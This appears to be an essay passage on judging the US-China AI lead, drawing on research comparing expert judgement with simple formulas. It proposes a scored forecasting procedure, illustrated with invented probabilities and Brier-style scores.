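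The formulas do not have to be good. In a 1979 article on what he called improper linear models, Robyn Dawes described a study in which judges predicted the marks of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student. The study measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual marks, where 1 would mean perfect predictions.

| Method | Correlation with actual marks |
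|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.33 |
| Formula with random weights, each in the right direction | 0.51 |
| Formula that weights every fact equally | 0.60 |

Judges lose accuracy partly because they are inconsistent. They may give a test score great weight for one student and little for the next, while even a crude formula gives it the same weight for every student. But someone still has to know which facts to include in the formula and whether each is a good or a bad sign. Dawes thought experts did this well but were bad at combining the facts afterwards.

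Meehl accepted one important exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, and then he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl worried that experts see such exceptions where there are none and override the formula far too often.

Political forecasting is closer to the AI case. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on questions such as whether a government would fall or a country's defence spending would rise. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their conclusions did better than those who explained everything with one theory, but even they did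 worse than good statistical models.

Tetlock's later work is more favourable to judgement. In forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers found volunteers who were accurate year after year. About an hour's training in how to think about probabilities improved people's accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. These forecasters answered precise questions, gave numerical probabilities and learned their scores, while the assessors in Marshall's office seldom did any of this in public.

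### How far the research applies to AI

Most of these studies concern recurring cases with known outcomes. A prison service can follow thousands of released prisoners and see which facts predicted reoffending. No decisive AI contest has taken place, so nobody can use past results to calculate how much weight to give chips, test scores or the speed at which armies adopt new software. Weighting each factor equally would avoid that calculation, but an analyst would still need some outcomes to check whether these were the right factors to count.

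Adding up factors also assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another, which is reasonable when assessing students but not when assessing AI if a chip shortage sets the limit. A rival government may hide its data centres, and a company may train its model to do well on a published test, whereas patients don't try to defeat the formula their doctor uses.

The finding about inconsistency probably applies to judgments of AI advantage too. An analyst who surveys chips, energy, talent, finance and military adoption and then gives an overall verdict is combining facts by judgment, which Dawes found people do badly. The analyst can give energy great weight in a report on China and little in a report on the Gulf states. Dawes's division of labour suggests a remedy in which experts choose the contest and the factors, then write down how much each factor changes the estimate.

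Some events in AI will justify overriding a simple count. If Chinese spies stole the best American model, for example, a forecaster should stop relying on the average lag between American and Chinese models since 2023. Such events are hard to recognize, because many news stories look like them.

### Qian's objection

Zilan Qian argues that people in Washington fail at this task. Qian thinks they discount the test results partly because they mistake China's resources, such as its engineers, power stations and data, for useful capabilities. This is the strongest objection to detailed judgement in the AI debate, because it concerns the factors a net assessor would want to add to a count.

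The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) illustrates the kind of reading she disputes. The September article reported that China appeared to be erasing the American lead that year. One of its examples was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world in July. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, so a reader who remembered only the July ranking would have mistaken a brief success for a trend.

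Qian's evidence on talent is that 87% of the Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still worked at one in 2025. Chinese researchers make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States. Leading Chinese companies pay about an eighth of what American ones do, and a shortage of chips gives their researchers less freedom to try out ideas.

Those figures describe people who had already moved. SAN reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in 2025 alone. So for every 100 who arrived in 2017, about 55 arrived each year before the 2025 drop and 11 after it. A study that followed the researchers of 2019 would miss this change. Qian could reply that a country keeps its existing researchers when fewer new ones arrive, so the effect on the best models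 would take years to appear. She claims only that talent will not matter much during a slowdown of limited length.

The value of extra electricity also depends on timing. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about ten times the 54 gigawatts added by the United States. Much of the Chinese total was solar and wind power, which runs at full capacity only part of the time. Qian argues that power cannot replace missing chips. That is probably right for the next year or two, but if China learns to make enough advanced chips in the 2030s, its spare electricity could become a large advantage.

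The weakest argument seems to be that China's surveillance system and huge internet companies will give it more data to train on. Qian replies that American and Chinese developers use much the same public internet, where only about 1.1 per cent of the content is in Chinese, and that Chinese companies seldom share their private data with one another. Raw text also matters less than it did. She cites an estimate that the first stage of training, which uses most of this text, will have fallen from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026. The later stages need specialised data and practice tasks, and China's industry for making them is still young.

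Supporters of net assessment can accept nearly all of this. The people Qian criticises assessed talent, electricity and data badly, and she corrected them by assessing the same factors better, asking whether each would change the result of a particular contest within a particular time. She could not have learned from an index score that electricity matters little while chips are scarce.

This reply leaves part of her objection unanswered. People can use a vague factor to dismiss any measurement if they don't have to say how much the factor matters, and the people she met in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough. If no measured lead could ever satisfy someone, neither more careful measurement nor a longer list of factors will change that person's mind.

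### A procedure both sides could accept

Someone who trusts totals and someone who prefers net assessment could still agree on how to test a claim about who is ahead:

1. Fix the contest. Say who is competing, what counts as winning and by what date.
2. Choose a measure, and state in advance the value that would change your mind.
3. Give a range or a set of probabilities, and say how far each outside factor moves them.
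4. Record the forecast where others can see it, and score it when the date arrives.

The first step keeps people from arguing about different things. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, proposes defining a lead by what a particular user can get done. By that definition, the US and China can both have a lead, for different users. An American model can do some tasks that no Chinese model can, but a user who needs to run a strong model on private computers without the developer's permission may find that only a Chinese one is suitable.

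Many published verdicts would fail the second step. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, judged both AI leadership and its direction to be "contested", with moderate confidence in each judgment. The page lists developments to watch but no result that would change the verdict to an American or a Chinese lead.

In January 2026 Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent, thought three to five years was a realistic time for China to catch up. Both would be right if the best Chinese model drew level in 2030 without going ahead. Lin and Yao would need to agree on a test,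 a margin and a single date before anyone could score their forecasts.

### The procedure applied to one claim

The example below applies the procedure to the claim that American companies could hold back every new frontier model for three months and still stay ahead of China. This is a modest version of what Amodei's pacing argument requires. The thresholds and probabilities are invented for illustration.

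The contest is to have the most capable general model available to customers in the second half of 2027. The measure is the Chinese lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, averaged over every day of those six months because half an index point can change the lag on a single day by up to three months. If American companies have already begun to delay their releases, the forecasters count from the day each model was ready.

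Supporters of the claim agree to give it up if the average lag is under five months, a threshold that allows three months for the delay and two for measurement error. Opponents agree to accept the claim if the lag is over nine months. If it is between five and nine, neither side has to concede.

One forecaster simply extends the trend. Chinese developers have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so this forecaster thinks the middle band is most likely and the other two are equally probable. The second forecaster is a net assessor who has studied the restrictions on rented chips and distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones so closely, compared with six or seven now. The assessor does not expect the restrictions to have their full effect by 2027, but gives a lag of more than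 nine months a much higher probability than the first forecaster does.

Each forecaster's score adds up the squared errors:

score = sum of (probability given to each outcome − result)²

The result is 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

| Average lag | Trend forecaster's probability | Assessor's probability | Trend forecaster's score if this happens | Assessor's score if this happens |
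|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 months | 20% | 5% | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| 5 to 9 months | 60% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Over 9 months | 20% | 45% | 1.04 | 0.56 |

Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome a one-in-three chance would score 0.67 whatever happened. The assessor beats that score if the lag is more than five months, but does worse than the trend forecaster if it is between five and nine. Detailed knowledge helps here only if the restrictions work about as well as the assessor expects.

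Forecasters can include other factors in the same way. Someone who believes that Chinese engineers or power stations will matter by 2027 can move ten percentage points from the top band to the bottom one, and will score worse if the lag grows. Someone who would not move any probability because of a factor has no reason to mention it in this contest, though it may be relevant to one with a later date.

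A single result would show little, since a good forecaster can be unlucky. The test would need many such questions, for example about the lag in hacking, the number of advanced chips China makes, or how long an army takes to put a new model into service. After several dozen answers, the average scores would begin to show whether the assessor's knowledge produced better forecasts than the trend alone. Meehl made the same comparison between clinicians and formulas.
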